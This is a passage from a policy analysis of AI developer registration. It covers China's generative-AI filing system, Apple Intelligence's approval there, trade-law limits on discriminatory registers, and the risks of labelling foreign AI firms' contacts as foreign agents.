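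*Bei'an*, the Chinese word for the filing duty, means putting something on record. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms required a company whose service could sway public opinion to file the algorithm's name, type and uses, along with a self-assessment, within ten working days of launch.

The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, added a security assessment. They cover services for the public in mainland China that can shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any general chatbot. They don't cover a company that uses a model only for its own work. The process now goes roughly like this:

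1. The company tests its service against a national safety standard and writes up the results.
2. It files its algorithm with the central internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the AI service with the CAC's provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement.
3. Officials question the company and test the service themselves.
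4. If they are satisfied, the CAC publishes the service's name and a filing number.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the safety standard that supports filing, testing and evaluation. The February 2024 version required companies to check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Companies that built on someone else's model had to choose one already on file, so nobody could openly sell the Chinese public a chatbot based on Meta's Llama.

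The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that an employee of a Hangzhou developer said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months. The regulator had turned the filing into a permit by refusing to complete it until it was satisfied with the answers. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, a commentary for the James Madison Institute, that the Chinese government now has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use.

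Even so, many services have passed. Cui (2025) gives the early totals, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* give the next ones. The latest totals are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's November 20 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

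| End of | Services on file | Products registered locally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | 64 | Not given |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The filing system has not stopped Chinese companies from launching AI services, although nobody outside the CAC knows how many it turned away or how many never applied. The system is still growing, and the 133 services added in September and October 2026 included three that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion. China's rules for such companions took effect only that July, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

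The last column of the table counts products that use a model already on file, for instance through its API. Their makers register with a local office through a lighter procedure and must show the model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product page. If the fictional Denver company sold its claims software to the Chinese public, its customers could see which model it used. Composer 2's American customers learned which model it used only after an outside developer found out. A democracy could copy this part of the Chinese system without copying the political tests or the veto.

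### Apple's two years

Apple is the clearest case of a foreign company going through the process. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, launched in the United States in October 2024. The next month, a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they used Chinese models that already had approval (MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China*, 2024). Apple talked to Baidu, ByteDance and Moonshot, then chose Alibaba, whose chairman announced the deal in February 2025.

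The two companies submitted several products to the CAC in early 2025. According to iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025), the applications were stuck that June, and the Financial Times linked the delay to the trade dispute between Washington and Beijing. The CAC listed Apple Intelligence on July 15, 2026. Li (2026), in *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列*, identifies the applicant as Apple's subsidiary in Shanghai.

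Apple then needed the filing number added to the network licence of its new folding iPhone. On October 15 Tim Cook, now Apple's executive chairman, said in Shanghai that a test version would come out later that month with translation, writing tools and image editing, but without the AI version of Siri. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) gives Apple's filing number, which contains the digits 20250616. If they stand for June 16, 2025, the CAC published the filing 13 months after that date. In November Apple extended its registration to iPads and Macs, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* (2026).

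It is hard to say whether this means that China has approved a foreign model. Apple Intelligence has its own filing, separate from the one for Alibaba's Qwen, so the CAC may have approved a model that Apple trained. But the list only shows the names of services, not which models they use. Alibaba has confirmed that Qwen will be part of Apple's Chinese version (Tolomia (2026), in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*). No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears to be on the list.

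It's also hard to say how much of the delay was due to Apple being foreign. The CAC cleared Apple's service on the same day as Samsung's and five from Chinese brands such as Huawei and Xiaomi. These seven were the first it had cleared specifically for smartphones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026), so the regulator may have been waiting to settle how to handle models that run on a phone. However, Chinese phone makers were already selling AI features that used approved online models. Apple could have done so earlier too, if the official's remark in 2024 was accurate and the trade dispute hadn't prevented it.

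American AI labs haven't had Apple's problem because they don't try to sell in China. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US commission that the big American companies block Chinese users and that China's Great Firewall blocks the same services. Even if China abolished its filing system, a student in Shanghai still couldn't open an ordinary ChatGPT account. Some Chinese users get around both barriers through resellers. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that China's state security ministry has warned them that such resellers may keep their data or substitute a different model without telling them.

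### What has kept models out of other markets

Users elsewhere have also lost access to AI products or waited longer for them, but registration was rarely the reason:

| Product | What happened | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Offline for about four weeks in spring 2023 | A privacy order |
| Google's Bard in the EU | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its launch in 180 countries | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator |
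| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licence has excluded EU companies since 2024 | Meta cited unpredictable regulation, and its dispute was mainly over privacy |
| Apple Intelligence in the EU | Reached iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the US launch | Apple's objections to EU competition law |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | Offline worldwide for a time in June 2026 | A US order against access by foreign nationals |
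| Apple Intelligence in China | Approved almost two years after the US launch | The filing system, and perhaps the trade dispute |

The Italian case is the best measured. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the block. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, apparently because many users found a way around the block. Italians' use of tools for evading internet restrictions rose over the same period.

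A law that raises the cost of serving a market can do more lasting damage. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the EU's privacy law drove about a third of the apps on Google's store out of the market, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have had little value. The GDPR also makes companies change how they handle data, which costs far more than filling in a form about it.

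The form itself should be cheap. The US Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that its proposed quarterly reports would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly a fifth of one employee's time. The estimate might be low, as officials' estimates of paperwork often are, but even ten times as many hours would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models.

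No published study seems to have isolated the effect of registering AI developers. The closest case to a voluntary exit is Tencent's exclusion of the EU, Britain and South Korea from some of its licences. All three also have strict privacy laws, so the exclusion can't be attributed to registration alone. On this evidence, a register that accepted every complete filing would probably keep few products out of a market. China's system kept products out because officials could withhold the filing number and block services that lacked one. A foreign developer would have to consider whether an American register might also be used to block products, and the Trump administration's informal blocking of American releases gives it some reason to worry.

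The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how disruptive a rule based on nationality can be. The order barred foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The United States lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, while Mythos was still limited to "trusted" American organisations in early July (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). Unless it also obliged every host to verify its users, a register of developers would avoid this problem, because it would require checks on a few dozen companies instead of millions of users.

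### How other governments might reply

If the United States made Beihu register, Beijing could easily announce a matching requirement for American developers. This would do them little direct harm, because they have no ordinary consumer business in China to lose. Apple would be more exposed, because it has yet to launch the new Siri there. If the launch needs another filing, the CAC could delay it without giving a reason or admitting any link to an American law. Washington would find such a delay hard to challenge, because a retaliatory review looks much like a careful one.

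Beijing could also keep its best models from foreign users, and it was considering this before anyone in Washington proposed a register. The Commerce Ministry led meetings in June and early July 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed, including some unreleased ones. Officials also raised the idea of making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may invest in AI start-ups, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Two of the report's sources said the access limits might apply only to future models.

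Reuters could not find out how the limits would work. Legal experts at a roundtable in May had suggested three tiers of rules, according to a summary in a Supreme People's Court journal. Developers of basic open-source tools would make a simple filing. More advanced models would go through a security review, and developers would have to keep the most sensitive ones private or offer them only inside China. In October Beijing went further and proposed the export controls on 23 technologies.

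The United States doesn't register foreign frontier AI developers, so these plans can't be retaliation for that. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, thinks Beijing saw Washington controlling the release of models like Mythos and wanted a similar power (*Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models*, 2026). Chinese officials also worried that the United States might use Mythos to attack Chinese software. They had already taken other steps, such as ordering Meta in April to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China.

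An American register might still influence how Beijing uses these powers. A ministry deciding whether Moonshot may publish its next model would probably consider the decision more carefully if the United States demanded a file on the model's training. Chinese limits on foreign access would also hurt China. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* says they could raise costs for American businesses but also weaken Beijing's claim that its open models help poorer countries develop. Airbnb could keep using its current copy of Qwen but would have to look elsewhere for the next version.

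The larger burden on American companies might come from friendly countries. OpenAI and Google sell almost everywhere, so they have more to lose from other countries' registers than Beihu has from an American one. If thirty governments each required 330 hours of paperwork, the total would be about 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five or six full-time employees. The biggest companies could easily absorb that, but a small American lab might skip some of those countries. The United States would also lose an argument it uses abroad. In a joint statement in November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies, and it could fairly ask why Washington had adopted a register for foreigners only.

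### Trade law and the security exception

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on services forbid members to favour one foreign country's suppliers over another's. In the sectors a country has agreed to open, it must also treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own. The United States has opened computer services, which probably include paid access to a model through an API, though no case has tested this. A register for every developer above a capability threshold would be unlikely to break these rules. A register only for foreign developers, or only for Chinese ones, would need to qualify for an exception.

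The likely excuse is the security exception, which lets a country take the action it considers necessary in a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each country decides for itself when the exception applies. WTO panels have rejected that view since 2019, when one ruled in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine that it could check whether an emergency existed.

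Two trade disputes over labels resemble AI registration. In 2020, after Beijing had tightened its control over Hong Kong, the United States ordered importers to mark goods from the city as made in "China". A WTO panel ruled in December 2022 that relations between the governments were tense but did not amount to an emergency. The second dispute was over the American meat labels that a federal court upheld against a free-speech challenge in 2014. The WTO found that the paperwork behind the labels put Canadian and Mexican livestock at a disadvantage. In December 2015 it authorised the two countries to impose about $1 billion a year in retaliatory tariffs, and Congress repealed the labels for beef and pork within two weeks. An American court could uphold a notice that says "made with a Chinese model" and the WTO could still rule against it, especially if American models needed no notice.

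However, China could not count on getting a remedy from the WTO. The United States appealed the Hong Kong ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so the ruling has no legal effect. The United States could appeal a ruling against it on AI in the same way. It could also argue that relations with China are worse now than they were in 2020. The practical limits on a discriminatory register are therefore mostly political and come from trading partners that might copy it or demand something in return.

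### The foreign-agent label

Calling Beihu's American contacts "foreign agents" would create different problems. Russia passed a foreign-agent law in 2012 and defended it by pointing to FARA. The law first applied to organisations that received money from abroad and engaged in loosely defined "political activity". They had to register, file extra accounts and put the "foreign agent" label on everything they published. Later amendments added media outlets and individuals, and since December 2022 the authorities have been able to list a person for being under "foreign influence" without showing that the person received any foreign money.

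In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), 73 organisations challenged Russia's foreign agent law at the European Court of Human Rights. Many had already closed because of fines or the cost of complying. The court found that Russia had violated their freedom of association, because the law's definitions were too vague for anyone to predict whom they covered and Russia had not shown why organisations with foreign funding needed such a damaging label. In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), which had 107 applicants, the court concluded that the law's purpose was to punish and intimidate people rather than to inform the public.

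Hungary's milder 2017 law required civil groups that received more than about €20,000 a year from abroad to register and describe themselves as organisations "in receipt of support from abroad". The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in *Commission v Hungary* (2020). The judges accepted that a government may want transparency about foreign money in public life, but objected that Hungary had treated every group above the threshold as suspect without evidence that any of them posed a real threat.

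Georgia shows how easily a government can borrow an American statute. In 2024 its parliament required media and civil groups that got more than 20% of their money from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power", but most refused. In 2025 it added a second law, which the ruling party advertised as a translation of FARA, with prison sentences of up to five years. Although the wording may be nearly the same, Georgian agents don't have the decades of exemptions, published opinions and court decisions that American agents can rely on.

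These rulings don't bind the United States, and they protect associations and journalists more than companies that sell software. Having to state its name and country harms a commercial developer much less than having to call itself an agent harms an environmental group. But a register for AI could reach well beyond developers. If Congress extended FARA to anyone who distributes a foreign model, an American university laboratory that altered Beihu's weights to study them and posted the result online might have to register as Beihu's agent, even if nobody at Beihu knew of the laboratory. The Justice Department's recent interest in protest groups suggests that officials with aims unrelated to AI might also use such a power.

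Australia, Britain and Canada all avoided the word "agent" in the names of their schemes. The European Commission also avoided it in its December 2023 proposal for a common register of lobbyists for non-EU governments, which included safeguards against stigmatising those registered. A register of AI developers could use a similarly neutral name without losing any information.

### When the signal is the purpose

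Some supporters of registration would answer that discouraging the use of Chinese models is a good aim. A government may think that a hospital shouldn't depend on a model whose maker must obey the Chinese Communist Party. If so, a public warning is less drastic than a ban and leaves the decision to the hospital. Governments put warnings on cigarettes because they want people to smoke less. Even the judges in the Hungarian case accepted that transparency about foreign influence can be legitimate.

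This is a reasonable argument for telling buyers something they don't know. It works less well for a register of Chinese developers, because buyers already know that Alibaba is Chinese. If Beihu's entry looked the same whether or not Beijing had a say in its releases, the hospital would learn nothing from it about the risk that worried the government. An Australian transparency notice is more informative because it covers a company's ties to a foreign government, not just its nationality.

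The warning also has to reach the buyer. A bank that buys Composer 2 is unlikely to look up Moonshot in a federal database, but it would notice a line on the product page like the one China requires. If the government also had evidence that the model wrote insecure code, it could publish that separately, and the bank could compare it with results from the same tests on American models.
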